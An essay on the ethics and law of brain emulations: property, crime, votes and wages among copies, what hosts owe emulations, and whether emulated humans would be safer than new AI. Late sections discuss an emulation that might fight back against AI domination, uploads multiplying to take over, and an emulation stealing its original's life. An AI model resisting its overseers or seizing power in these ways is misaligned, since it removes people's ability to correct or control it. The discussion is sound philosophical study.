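Unlike one person who is torn about selling a house, Nora and Nina could sell the same house to two buyers on the same afternoon. Companies avoid this by giving named people the power to sign. A joint Nora could do the same, but the ten would have to choose those people. If each has a vote, Nina's branch would win every time by eight to two and control the whole $600,000, which is more than it would get under the per-head rule.

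Rothblatt's separation procedure, modelled on divorce, would let a version leave, and one version could also start it against another that had become self-destructive. As in a divorce, the property would still have to be divided, so a judge would need one of the other rules.

Sharing only certain rights is easier to defend. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that closely related copies might have collective rights in things such as intellectual property and reputation. If Nora wrote a song before the scan, ten people could each collect a tenth of the royalties without sharing a bank account or a name.

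### What if Nora signs an agreement first?

Nora could set the terms herself before the scan. She might write that she keeps the house, that each emulation gets $100,000, and that an emulation who makes copies must provide for them from her own share. Each copy would remember signing, so none could say she hadn't known the terms.

But Nell could remember signing without having signed. If every branch continues Nora, then Nell did sign. If Nell is a new person, she only quasi-remembers signing, in Parfit's term, as Jane quasi-remembers Paul's trip to Venice. Jane wouldn't owe Paul's hotel bill, and contract law doesn't normally bind people to promises that somebody else made before they existed.

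This argument doesn't help Nell much, because her claim to the money rests on the same kind of memory. If she counts as Nora when it comes to earning the money, she also counts as Nora when it comes to signing the agreement. If she isn't Nora, then Nora could give the money away on any terms she liked, and Nell is entitled only to what the agreement gives her. Either way, the agreement can settle who gets Nora's property.

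Nora's agreement can't settle what Nell does with her life. Suppose Nora had also promised that each emulation would work for the host for ten years. If Nell is a new person, Nora had no more right to promise her labour than parents have to sell a child's. If Nell is Nora, she can still quit a job she agreed to, though she might owe damages. One signature could also commit thousands of people. Bostrom and Shulman warn that even informed consent may not protect digital minds, since an unusually compliant person could copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass" to meet demand for compliant workers.

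The terms will depend on what Nora expects to happen to her. If she thinks she might wake up as any of the three, she has a selfish reason to be fair to all of them. If she is sure she will stay in her body, she may leave the emulations nothing, and Nell will then remember thinking this was fair.

*Rules*, the law chapter of Hanson's later book *The Age of Em*, points out that people could consult archived minds about their wishes. If the wording is unclear, technicians could start a copy of Nora saved just before the signing and ask what she meant, but that copy would be an eleventh person who remembered earning the money.

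### The bank and the husband

The bank lent $100,000 to one woman and doesn't want to collect it from ten. If the debt were divided per head, each would owe $10,000. If it were divided per branch, Nora and Nell would owe about $33,300 each, and Nina's eight about $4,200 each. Either way, the bank loses money whenever one of them goes broke or stops running. The obvious solution is to pay the creditors before dividing what is left, as executors do when someone dies. That is why the estate above is $600,000 rather than $700,000.

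This doesn't work if Nora has debts and no property. If her copies started free of the loan, anyone in debt could make a copy, let the original go bankrupt and carry on as the copy. If every copy owed the full amount separately, the bank could collect a million dollars on a loan of $100,000. Joint liability avoids both results. The bank can demand the whole sum from any of the ten but can collect it only once, and whoever pays can recover the others' shares. But if the other nine have spent everything, Nell may have to repay the whole loan and be unable to recover their shares.

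Hanson suggests that, if the law allowed it, lenders could make new loans to a family of copies as a whole, or refuse anyone whose copy had deliberately defaulted. Refusal would punish Nell for something Nina did, but it would also give all the copies a reason to watch each other.

A judge can't divide Nora's marriage as if it were property. Shares per head or per branch would give her husband up to ten wives, which bigamy laws forbid, and treating the ten as one legal person would marry him to people he has never met. Nora can't solve this in her agreement either, because he hasn't signed it. The least bad rule is probably the one Hanson assumes, that exclusive relationships stay with the person who was copied. Nell would then start out single and could marry anyone, including him if he and Nora divorced. This would be very painful for her, because she would remember the wedding and love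 him as much as Nora does.

Children are different, because more than one adult can look after a child. Briggs and Nolan, in *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, list special family duties among the things that fission makes unclear. A family court could leave custody with Nora and still make Nell help pay for the child's upkeep from her share of the estate, since Nora would have spent some of that money on the child.

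### A crime committed before the scan

Suppose Nora robbed someone the week before the scan, and all ten people remember doing it. The sentence for the robbery is ten years in prison.

If only the original can be guilty, anyone planning a crime could arrange for copies to enjoy the proceeds while the original sat in prison. After destructive uploading, there would be nobody to punish. Dividing a ten-year sentence per head would give each of the ten one year, so copying would become a way to shorten prison terms. If the sentence were divided by branch, Nora and Nell would each serve three years and four months, and Nina's eight would serve five months each. If everyone served the full term, one robbery would lead to a total of a hundred years in prison.

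Bostrom and Shulman give a reason for holding every copy responsible. Courts already punish people for crimes they committed long ago, and two copies may be more alike than one person is at twenty and at sixty. If an old man can be guilty of a robbery he committed in his youth, it is hard to see how Nell can be innocent of one she remembers from last week. The case is even stronger on Lewis's account, because all ten copies already shared the body that committed the robbery.

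The opposing argument is that there was one robbery, with one victim and one robber. Whether this matters depends on what the punishment is for. The victim should be repaid once, so the ten can divide that debt like any other. If prison is also meant to protect the public, each copy has to be considered separately, because having nine duplicates doesn't make a violent person less dangerous. Deterrence has to work on Nora before the crime, and the threat of prison is weaker if she expects most of her future copies to go free, especially if she thinks she might be one of them. None of this shows that a hundred years in total is deserved, and a judge who found that absurd could jail some of the ten and supervise the rest. But all ten remember the robbery equally well, so the judge would have no good reason to choose one over another.

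The date of the scan matters a great deal, because an emulation started from a scan made before the robbery neither committed the robbery nor remembers it, even if the scan was of the robber's brain. *Rules* suggests using copies archived just before a key event to find out what someone knew and intended at the time. Detectives could ask such a copy of Nora whether she was planning the robbery, and she might confess to an intention she had never acted on.

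Normally, only the copy who commits a crime after a split should be held responsible for it. In a footnote, Hanson mentions an alternative, holding all copies responsible for what any one of them does, which he calls viable but perhaps not the best rule. If the punishment is a fine, he says, the family could insure its members against each other. That would make some sense for people who live together and share their money, but much less for Nell, who may not have spoken to Nina for years.

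Lawyers have started to discuss this problem for today's AI agents. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) identifies the main difficulty as working out which AI did the harm when agents can copy, split and merge. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) explains that if the law treats two agents with different goals as one, penalties fall on the wrong agent and don't deter the culprit. Copies of a person start with the same goals, so punishing Nell might deter Nina at first. This would stop working as they grew apart, and it would never work if Nina didn't care what happened to Nell. Bostrom and Shulman raise the harder case of copies who would gladly sacrifice themselves for a shared cause. Threatening any one of these copies would achieve nothing, so Bostrom and Shulman suggest that penalties might have to target the group's goals or whoever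 created the group.

### Votes and benefits

Elections are the easiest thing for copies to distort. If every legal person has a vote, Nina's branch has eight votes, and a richer person could have a million. Nina could split before polling day and merge with her copies the day after. In *Strange Intelligence*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel (2026) calls beings that can divide and merge at will "fission-fusion monsters" and argues that individual rights require stable, countable people.

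Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect that if humans could duplicate themselves, voters would change the constitution to stop elections from depending on who could afford the most "voting-clones". One possibility is to make the creator share a vote with the copies. Nora, Nell and Nina would each have a third of a vote, and after Nina's copying, each of her eight would have a twenty-fourth. A commenter on *Ideas wanted*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, proposes the same rule and notes that total voting power would never change. If copies start with their predecessor's opinions, election results would shift only when somebody changed their mind.

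This is fair in the first week, when Nina's eight agree about nearly everything. Thirty years later, they might live in different cities and support different parties, but each would still have a twenty-fourth of a vote, while human twins would have a full vote each. Another commenter suggests making new copies wait for a vote until they have diverged, as children wait eighteen years. That would eventually treat the eight as full citizens, but a billionaire could start a million copies now and win an election later. It might work better to give each copy a fraction of a vote at first and a full vote after a long wait, if the law also limited how many copies anyone could make.

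Bostrom and Shulman think that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society must either modify the rule of one person, one vote or regulate who creates such minds. They would consider restricting the political power of illegally made copies, to remove the incentive to make them. The restriction would fall on the copies, who broke no law. A commenter on *Ideas wanted* would instead punish the maker by transferring the maker's property and rights to the illegal copy. Another asks what would happen if someone made a hundred illegal copies, since a hundredth of the maker's property may be too little to live on.

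That objection is much stronger for money than for votes, because having only a twenty-fourth of a vote doesn't threaten anyone's survival. Shulman and Bostrom consider a government that pays everyone a basic income because AI has taken their jobs. If emulations have an equal claim to it and can multiply quickly, the budget soon runs out. Equal payments would fall below what a human needs to survive, towards the much smaller amount that keeps an emulation running. If officials tried to do the most good per dollar, nearly all the money would go to emulations, since the sum that keeps a human alive for a day might run an emulation for a year. The government would have to favour humans or restrict copying.

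To test whether limits on copying emulations would be unfair, Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. Any society with a welfare system would quickly limit this, perhaps with quotas or by requiring parents to post a bond covering each child's needs. If such limits would be acceptable for humans, similar limits may be acceptable for emulations. The comparison is convincing, but it supports only limits on making copies, not worse treatment of existing copies.

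*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the paper for conflating two ways in which digital minds could outweigh humans. A single digital mind might benefit more from a resource than any human could, or a great many might each benefit about as much as a human does. The criticism is fair, but large numbers alone are enough to cause the basic-income problem, because the budget will run out even if each of Nina's copies has exactly the same claim as Nora.

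Someone might even try to claim extra shares before making any copies. Briggs and Nolan imagine six people sharing a pie cut into six slices. Each person gets 32 units of enjoyment from a first slice and half as much from each further slice. One of them announces that doctors will divide her into a hundred people next week. If Lewis is right that all hundred already exist, giving her the whole pie adds 31 units for each of them, or 3,100 in total, while the other five lose only 160 between them. Anyone who wants to maximise total happiness, counted person by person, should therefore give her the whole pie. Briggs and Nolan find this absurd, and suggest that happiness could be added up over short stages of lives instead of over whole persons. A benefits office could also reject such a claim by ignoring copies that haven't been made yet.

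### Why copying could push wages down

Most copies would have to work for a living, and Hanson's best-known argument is that they would earn very little. He imagines a contract lawyer who does not particularly want copies of herself but would agree to one if its life would be worth living. The copy would need to earn enough to run its hardware, repay the loan that bought the hardware and live at some minimum standard. As long as lawyers earn more than that, she can keep agreeing to more copies. Each copy competes with every other lawyer, so wages fall until the next copy's life would no longer seem worth living to her.

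Most lawyers might refuse to do this, but Hanson's argument needs only a few to accept, provided there are too many of them to collude to keep wages high. The wage would then fall to nearly the lowest that any of them will take, and a large share of all contract lawyers would be copies of the person willing to take it. Lenders would look for more people like her, and after many rounds of copying, most of the population would be people who value life even when it is hard or short.

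Hanson told Gizmodo that a copy's wage would have to cover the cost of renting and running the hardware, the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever it takes to get two good workers to compete for the job. To take invented figures, if training a lawyer costs $200,000 and 10,000 copies use the training, each has to earn back only $20. Hardware would be the main expense, and if it became cheap, the wage could be far below what a human needs for food and rent.

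The argument depends on three assumptions: hardware is cheap and quick to build, the law lets people copy themselves and enforces their loans, and one worker is about as good as another. Hanson accepts that the last assumption fails in some jobs. A thousand identical novelists would offer less variety than a thousand different ones, and people learn most jobs from co-workers, so employers could absorb new copies only gradually. In his formal model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, wages rise at first, while machines make human workers more productive, and fall only after machines have taken over most jobs.

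He also assumed that emulations would arrive before anyone could build AI with human abilities. If the neuroscientists' median forecast of 2125 is right, that order now looks unlikely. Wages could still collapse if AI comes first. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar argument about AI that can do everything human workers do. If production also needs something scarce that investors can't quickly expand, adding workers makes each one worth less, until the wage barely covers the cost of keeping the cheapest worker going. An emulation would then compete with AI that might be cheaper to run than a whole emulated brain.

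Bryan Caplan, another economist, criticized Hanson's view in two posts for Econlib (2016), saying that its reasoning isn't rigorous even if emulations are possible. In the second, he predicts that a large majority of emulations would effectively be slaves. He argues that most humans wouldn't see them as human, and that humans would choose at the start which brains to copy and what the copies woke up to. If he is right, the theory of wages hardly matters, because most emulations wouldn't be paid. His objection is strongest where the law treats emulations as property. Legal personhood would weaken it, though employers could still choose to copy only the most obedient people.

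Low wages needn't make everyone poor. Hanson expects total wealth to grow, so a human who owned shares in the companies lending to emulations could stop working and still get richer. But someone whose only asset is the ability to work would lose it. Hanson concedes that many people won't spread their investments in time and that politicians often miss deals that would benefit everyone. He would rather tax emulations and their copies than ban them, and give the money to people who lose out. In a footnote he admits that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich.

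Limiting the number of copies would keep wages up more directly. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, Hanson objects that limits and minimum wages would make slavery more tempting. He compares this with Russia, where gunpowder made the steppe safe to farm and land became plentiful. Landlords would otherwise have had to compete for workers, so they tied the peasants to their estates. Enslaving an emulation that costs $10 a year to run gains little if free workers earn about the same, but a great deal if they earn thousands. This is a good reason to inspect computers when wages are high, but a weak reason to let wages collapse, because low wages protect people from slavery by leaving free workers no better off financially than slaves.

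Shulman and Bostrom's bond might be a better limit, since it would give each new copy some savings. If the law required $25,000 per copy, Nina could use $175,000 of her $200,000 to make seven copies and keep $25,000 for herself. The per-branch rule would also give each of the eight $25,000, but without a bond she could keep making copies until each had almost nothing. If hardware cost $5,000 a year, $25,000 would let each of them run for five years without working, so they could turn down the worst jobs.

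## What would the people running an emulation owe it?

An emulation with savings can turn down a bad job only if its host lets it refuse. The host could pause it, restore it from a backup made before it refused, or adjust it until it liked the work. Whether or not the law allows this, if the emulation has experiences and wishes of its own, the people running it have to ask what they may morally do to it.

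### When in doubt, treat it like the original

Researchers will probably emulate mice long before they emulate people, so the question will come up first for animals. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014), a co-author of the 2008 roadmap, calls the moral status of emulated animals uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with living animals. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015) summarises a talk in which he suggested that an experiment too painful to do on a living mouse may also be too painful for an emulated one. Researchers should be cautious because nobody can tell whether the emulated mouse feels anything.

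Sandberg is just as cautious about human emulations. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he says that one that suffers is as bad as a suffering human, and that even if we doubt that emulations feel anything or deserve rights, "it is better to assume they do." Wasting money on a program that feels nothing is a less serious mistake than ignoring one that does feel, which may amount to torturing a person.

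Bostrom and Shulman defend a related principle, that two beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. Their principle won't persuade anyone who, like Seth, doubts that silicon could be conscious. Sandberg's rule is meant for people who can't resolve that doubt.

Following the rule could be expensive. Sandberg thinks flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations "we have a duty to take care of". The fly models already contain errors in their chemistry, and similar errors in a human emulation might cause seizures or constant terror. Sandberg argues that if it would be wrong to pull the plug on a human in that condition, it would be wrong to do it to the emulation. BioEdge quotes his worry that laboratories could have many such "patients", who would need a lot of resources and have no realistic chance of a cure.

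A laboratory, unlike a hospital, can store its patient. A stored file feels nothing and costs little to keep. Sandberg isn't sure whether researchers may store a damaged emulation while they try to make a better version. Storage keeps open the chance of repair. But if engineers start a healthy emulation from the original scan, they haven't obviously cured anybody, because the new emulation was never ill and the damaged one is still in storage. The laboratory owes repair to the damaged emulation itself, and storing it with no plan or money for that is hard to distinguish from deleting it.

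### Pausing, speed and privacy

The analogy with a biological human gives less guidance about things that nobody can do to a biological human, such as pausing them. The nearest medical equivalent is a general anaesthetic, which does little harm if the patient has agreed to it and wakes up the same day. An emulation paused for twenty years would wake up no older and might find that its husband had died. BioEdge asks whether emulations could demand to run from time to time. Without some such right, a right not to be deleted would protect them very little, because a host could keep all of an emulation's files and never run it.

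Speed raises a similar problem. In a talk that Gizmodo reported, Sandberg asked whether an emulation has a right to live in real time so that it can deal properly with people outside. At a tenth of normal speed, less than two years would pass for an emulation while its newborn grandchild grew up. At a thousand times normal speed, a ten-second silence on the telephone would last nearly three hours. Either way, it would lose touch with the people it knew. A fixed speed might not suit everyone, though, because running slowly is cheaper and some emulations might prefer it to working. An emulation needs a say in its own speed and enough time at normal speed to keep in touch.

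A host can also read, change and copy an emulation's memories without leaving a trace. As a remedy, Sandberg, quoted in Chomanski's *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022), proposes strict privacy protection, together with legal protection or ownership of the hardware that emulations run on, which is "in a sense their physical bodies". Encryption or tamper-resistant machines might help too.

Encryption that protects an emulation from snooping would also keep out anyone trying to rescue it. Bostrom and Shulman think society will need to govern what happens on any machine that can hold a mind, including privately owned ones, because someone could secretly imprison or abuse digital minds there. They suggest sending in a digital mind as an inspector. It would have full access, report whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memory of everything else. This would protect private information,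 but if the inspector is conscious, it would lose some of its own memories after every inspection, so it would have to agree to that beforehand.

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that if other copies of an emulation exist, deleting one seems "at worst like property damage," because someone can restore it from backup. He likes this answer partly because it doesn't require anyone to find out whether emulations are conscious. But what a host owes an emulation can depend on whether it is conscious. Suppose a host torments an emulation for an afternoon and then restores it from that morning's backup. The host has the same file as before. If the emulation was conscious, somebody still suffered for hours, even if deleting a person who has a recent copy does them no harm.

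### Can the original agree on the emulation's behalf?

Consent would make a host harder to fault, and the first person to ask is the one who is going to be scanned. But that person would have to decide without knowing the odds. Live Science compares destructive scanning to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success, and MIT's McGovern Institute reports that scientists don't agree on what would make an emulation good enough. The institute quotes a researcher, Brown, who fears that people could hurt themselves by giving up their health or agency for a digital model that isn't really them. Gäb pointed out that a dying patient has less to lose.

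Agreeing to preservation isn't the same as agreeing to emulation, either. Only about half of the cryonicists in a survey that McKenzie and colleagues cite expected an emulation of their brain to be them, and the others may have signed up hoping that doctors would one day repair their bodies. A company that holds their brains would need to have asked them separately about emulation.

A harder question is whether the original can consent for an emulation that doesn't exist yet. Suppose Nora agrees that a laboratory may start an emulation of her, called Nell, test it for a week and then delete it. Nora seems the right person to ask, because Nell will start with exactly her values and nobody else can predict so well what Nell would accept. If Nell is Nora, Nora is deciding about her own future, as people do when they write instructions for their care in case they develop dementia. If Nell is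 someone new, nobody could have asked her before she existed, but the same is true of every child, and few people think that parents wrong their children just by having them.

However, parents who choose to have a child don't get to choose when it dies. Nora also has a conflict of interest, since she can collect a fee for a week that Nell has to live through. By Thursday Nell may care a great deal about the following week. She may also remember assuming, when she signed, that she would be the one who went home.

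Nora's agreement can therefore make it acceptable to start Nell, if Nell's life is likely to be decent, but it can't authorise everything that happens afterwards, just as a patient who consents to one operation hasn't agreed to the next. Bostrom and Shulman hold that an AI capable of informed consent shouldn't be made to work without it. By that standard, the laboratory has to ask Nell herself whether she will work, and she can refuse.

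Nell's refusal would be worth little if she couldn't keep running afterward. A volunteer in a drug trial can withdraw and leave, but if Nell withdraws and the laboratory shuts down her program, she gets the outcome she was trying to avoid. A laboratory that means to let emulations withdraw has to pay to keep running them after the experiment, and it shouldn't start them if it can't afford that. It also can't treat silence as agreement, because an emulation it has paused can't object.

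Nell might instead ask to be deleted. The laboratory could first offer to pause her, which is reversible, while engineers check whether a fault in the emulation is causing her distress. If they found none and she kept asking, her request would be analogous to a patient's request for assisted dying, and people would disagree about it for the same reasons.

### At the host's mercy

An emulation can refuse only through a machine that its host controls. Chomanski thinks this dependence would remain a moral problem even if engineers could prevent needless suffering. He borrows a definition from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis, who says one person is vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs to flourish, can get it only from him, and he is free to withhold it. Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree. She is less vulnerable if several independent people could supply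 what she needs, if she needs it less, or if rules limit when he can withhold it.

By this measure an emulation is about as vulnerable as anyone could be. It needs a running computer to exist, which perhaps only one company can provide, and anyone with access to the system can erase or alter its mind. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza open *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* with Frankenstein's creature telling its maker what he owes it. Chomanski quotes their view that someone who can send disasters into a simulated world, raise its dead and return it to an earlier save point has "the obligations of a god".

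An emulation with an adult's mind could depend on others as completely as an infant does, for as long as it runs and without having chosen to. Small children grow out of their dependence. Adults make themselves vulnerable when they fall in love or board a plane, but they choose to do so, and usually for less than a lifetime.

To test whether this makes creating emulations wrong, Chomanski imagines a genie who makes an offer to a man named Balthasar. The genie will turn a frozen embryo into a child with a good chance of a decent life, but the child will carry a hidden device that can change its moods, intelligence and personality or kill it. Only Balthasar will have the controls. He could accept the offer if he and everyone else always did what justice requires, but accepting would be wrong in a world of sadists. Chomanski concludes that whether it is wrong to create such a vulnerable being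 depends on what other people are likely to do with their power over it, and so on the institutions that restrain them.

Someone could object that a person whose life depends entirely on another's will is unfree even if the other is kind. Chomanski's own example is compatible with this objection, since a perfectly just Balthasar would presumably hand over the controls once the child grew up. If so, a host owes an emulation good treatment and as much control as the host can safely give up. This is a good reason for emulations to own their hardware, as Sandberg proposes.

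Real hosts are neither selfless nor sadistic, and Chomanski points out that the same is true of regulators. He considers licences for creating emulations, review boards like those that oversee medical research, and something like child protection services. He finds little evidence that the existing versions of these work well, and expects officials to be as self-interested as the scientists they supervise. He would rather let emulations buy protection from competing agencies, or choose their own citizenship and pay taxes in return. Rival agencies would have a reason to look for abused emulations, because each one would be a potential customer. If the emulation is the same person as the original, the original could hire an agency before the scan.

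Under that definition, competition would make emulations less vulnerable by giving them more suppliers. But it relies on emulations having money and being able to call for help. If Hanson is right about wages, most would earn barely enough to keep running. And a host that could edit an emulation's wish to leave would have no need to offer it better terms. Chomanski himself worries that jurisdictions might compete for business by narrowing what counts as abuse.

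Damaged emulations would be worst off, because they might be unable to sign a contract or even describe what was wrong. Chomanski sees the same problem with emulated animals and suggests letting outsiders sue on an animal's behalf and keep part of the damages. That might protect Sandberg's "patients" better than an agency would, although it would give those outsiders a financial interest in finding abuse.

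### Emma

Chomanski worries mainly about hosts who abuse their power. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a company that could do terrible things to an emulation in the course of making it safe.

Their story is set in 2080, when a company called OpenMind builds an emulation named Emma to do useful work. OpenMind combines scans of thousands of volunteers rather than copying one person, so her mind is incoherent at first, and she spends a long time in something like a dream or a psychosis before she can think clearly. The company then tries to align her, which means shaping her goals to suit human values and checking that they stay that way. It places her in virtual situations that she believes are real. When she makes a choice it dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts her and tests her again. It also resets her to earlier states, partly because she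 works better when she is fresh.

This stage takes about ten million years of Emma's time and just under two years of everyone else's. If a single Emma lived through all of it, an engineer's one-second remark would last about two months for her. Copies of her then go through about ten billion more subjective years of testing before OpenMind puts her on general sale and offers special editions to armies and totalitarian regimes.

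Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in OpenMind's treatment of Emma. OpenMind creates her for its own purposes, foreseeing the harm, and destroys many versions of her. It makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, watches her thoughts and stunts her abilities. It also confines her, exploits her labour and gives her no say in the rules she lives under. To justify its conduct, OpenMind would have to answer all ten charges and show that it hadn't missed any others. Ruling out others would be difficult, because a mind with such a strange history might suffer in ways no human can imagine.

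Several of these wrongs come from the purpose of the testing. The company wants to know how Emma will behave when she is free and unobserved, so it has to watch her while she believes she is both. The brainwashing is the most disturbing. When Emma begins to think it wrong for humans to dominate AI systems, OpenMind deletes the belief to stop her from fighting back, regardless of whether it is true.

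Bradley and Saad infer from this a strong presumption against creating such a system. Anyone who makes a mind as capable as Emma's has good reason to align it, since an unaligned one could be dangerous. But aligning it is likely to involve many of these wrongs, and the maker would have to avoid or justify each of them. Until someone knows how to do that, the way to avoid both the danger and the wrongs is not to create the mind. Bradley and Saad don't say that ethical alignment is impossible or that Emma's treatment would be typical.

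The presumption is stronger for Emma than it would be for an emulation of Helen, the retired teacher. A faithful emulation of Helen would start with an adult's values and abilities, so nobody would have to lead it out of madness. A host that didn't plan to sell the emulation's labour would also have less reason to reshape it. Engineers would still have to work through faulty early versions. How much testing Helen's emulation would need depends on whether emulated humans are safe.

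### Could Emma's makers justify it?

Once Emma exists, OpenMind can't defend the next painful test as a condition of her existence, because it could stop testing her. It might still say that her life is good overall and that she would otherwise never have existed, and it could even give her long stretches of pleasure to make up for the testing. Bradley and Saad quote Schwitzgebel's answer that supporting a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle him to steal $1,000 from her, though the comparison isn't perfect, since the colleague would have existed anyway. Being kind to a later version of Emma also wouldn't make things up to the versions OpenMind has deleted.

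The company might instead claim to be preventing something worse, since a less scrupulous rival could win the race if the company slowed down to treat Emma well. Bradley and Saad reply that every company can use this excuse, and that using it helps cause the race. They say less to someone who fears that an unaligned Emma could do enormous harm, pointing out only that people have often used the greater good to excuse atrocities. People do accept quarantine, which confines innocent carriers of a disease to protect everyone else. That comparison might justify confining an emulation that already exists, as briefly and gently as possible, but it doesn't justify creating Emma in order to sell her work.

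Perhaps OpenMind could make Emma want all this. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft designed to long for its fatal dive into the sun. It knows its designers gave it this desire and joyfully approves. Bostrom and Shulman don't think it's generally wrong to give an AI particular motives, though they would avoid creating a miserable mind even if it approved of its own creation. Bradley and Saad answer that nobody can build Emma with the right desires from the start, so the company would have to train them into her and justify that training. They add that a mind should have the chance to reflect on its values and change them.

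The reply is weaker still for an emulation of a particular person. A host that made Helen's emulation love data entry would be overwriting her earlier wishes, whereas Sun Probe's designers didn't have to remove anyone's. Editing can be a kindness, for example to relieve depression, when the emulation asks for it, understands what will change and can have it reversed. Emma's consent doesn't meet these conditions, because OpenMind can't ask permission for the process that produces her agreement and can't fully inform her while its tests depend on deceiving her.

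Finally, OpenMind might doubt that Emma feels anything. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable, on present evidence, to put the chance that she has interests like a human's below 1%. Even at 1%, ten billion years of testing amounts to an expected hundred million years of treating a person this way. Airlines and drinks companies aren't allowed to impose anything close to a 1% risk of grave harm on their customers. Someone convinced by Seth might choose a lower figure, but would have to be very confident that Emma lacks human-like interests before treating the risk as negligible.

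Bradley and Saad apply the same argument to future successors of today's language models. Their boldest suggestion is a worldwide moratorium on more advanced systems, which they admit may be unrealistic. They also propose bans on particular designs, legal protections, and a tax that increases the more signs a system shows of having interests and the worse its owner treats it. A tax might discourage mistreatment, but a rich enough company could pay it and keep mistreating its systems.

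Saving backups might avoid destroying any of the Emmas, but Bradley and Saad object that no one has said when to make them or how to ensure that nobody eventually deletes them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a developer could preserve the states of early AIs and compensate them later, once strict safety measures were no longer necessary. But a host that resets Emma after a painful test usually keeps the file from before the test, and that version of her was never hurt. To compensate the version that was hurt, the host would have to save her state at the end of the test.

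## Would emulated humans behave more safely than newly built AI?

In Bradley and Saad's story, governments have banned AI more advanced than the leading system of 2030, and researchers have turned to brain emulation instead. OpenMind tested Emma for billions of subjective years because it didn't trust her, but some people in the story expect less trouble from emulations. They think humanity will get emulations to share human values because it has a mostly non-catastrophic record of doing so with human brains.

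To see whether they are right, we can compare a finished emulation that is faithful to a decent adult with a finished, newly built AI of about the same abilities. A system is "safe" here if it won't harm people or take power over them, even when nobody could stop it.

### What an emulation would inherit

An emulation would begin with its original's motives. It would already love its children, recoil from killing and understand why people keep promises. Developers of newly built AI have to train such traits into a system, and they can't easily check what it has learned. Supporters of emulation therefore argue that we could trust emulated people about as much as we trust ordinary people.

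Bostrom examines this argument in his book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, gives two of his doubts: copying someone's values might take a more faithful emulation than copying their ability to do a job, and humans are often not very nice.

The first doubt is serious because engineers would notice some errors much sooner than others. They would quickly find out if an emulated accountant couldn't add, but they might not notice a weakened conscience until the emulation had a chance to steal. A wrongly identified transmitter, like the one in the fly model, could weaken the circuits that restrain anger. OpenMind expects to fix Emma's faults by adjusting her wiring and other settings through trial and error. If engineers stop adjusting when an emulation does its job well, they may leave faults in its character uncorrected.

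Emulations have one advantage over newly built AI, because the original person's friends and family could talk to the emulation and say whether it still seemed like her. No one can check a newly built AI this way, since there is no original to compare it with. Friends and family would probably notice large changes, though they would miss subtle ones.

Even a perfect emulation would be only as trustworthy as a human being. *3. Uploading*, part of a series of posts on AI and ethics, warns against confusing human desires with concern for what other humans desire. Stalin had human desires, and people need locks and police because sharing human nature isn't enough to make them safe. The post says that we call it love when one person puts another's wishes first, and that even very good parents aren't completely selfless. A fully trustworthy AI would want nothing for itself, and no human is like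 that. One member of the Bostrom reading group suggested that elephants might be a better model because they are intelligent and don't hunt or make war, but another replied that elephants kill hundreds of people a year.

*3. Uploading* accepts that most people have a conscience and some sense of fairness, and considers them less badly misaligned than a "paperclip maximizer", the standard example of an AI that would turn everything into paperclips because it values nothing else. *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation*, a post about simulating a brain's growth from the start instead of scanning an adult brain, bases its case for safety on this difference. It argues that a system indifferent to everything we value is more likely to cause human extinction than one that hates us. An emulation with ordinary selfish motives would probably leave the rest of humanity somewhere to live.

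That is a good reason to think emulations are less likely to wipe everyone out, but a weaker reason to expect them to treat people well. Human motives include revenge and the enjoyment of power, while a system that cares only about paperclips has no interest in humiliating anyone. *3. Uploading* expresses doubt that an emulated tyrant would be satisfied with a virtual palace and virtual servants, because dictators also want security, admiration and obedience, and they make too many enemies to retire safely.

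Societies cope with selfish people partly by making sure that no one is much stronger than everyone else combined. Emulation could remove that protection. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that if uploads were fast and easy to copy, a single one could become a vast population of quick thinkers. It criticises Hanson's *The Age of Em* for assuming that some biological humans would keep living off their investments, arguing that such clever uploads should find a way to take that income too. Safety would therefore depend on how a person behaves when nobody can resist them, and most people's lives provide no evidence about that.

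*Alignment as uploading with more steps* makes the more modest claim that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original and, if it became all-powerful, would guard her and try to improve her life. The post grants that an emulation forced to work constantly for nothing might try to steal its original's life, which it would regard as its own, and that torture could turn almost any emulation against its original. This loyalty would be valuable to the person who was scanned but would offer little to her neighbours. The post doesn't claim otherwise, because it rejects the idea of "human values" and aims only to make one mind loyal to one other.

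### How well could people predict it?

People have a lot of practice predicting each other. They know that tired people make mistakes, that flattery works, and that someone who cheats at cards may cheat at business. Nobody has that kind of experience with a new type of mind. Bostrom agrees that familiarity with humans makes an emulation's abilities easier to understand at first, but he adds that engineers might design an AI from the beginning to be understandable. Today's language models were not designed that way, and their developers have to investigate what they have learned after training.

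Our knowledge of human behaviour also comes from people who have bodies, live at one speed and can't be copied. An emulation might have no body and might watch its hosts start and delete its copies every day. In a comment on *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation*, one reader predicts that such beings would come to value life quite differently from us. The post's author calls this a very good point and suggests storing copies instead of killing them, so they can be revived later. That might preserve the emulations' respect for life, although a mind that treats death as temporary might still be careless with people who have no backup.

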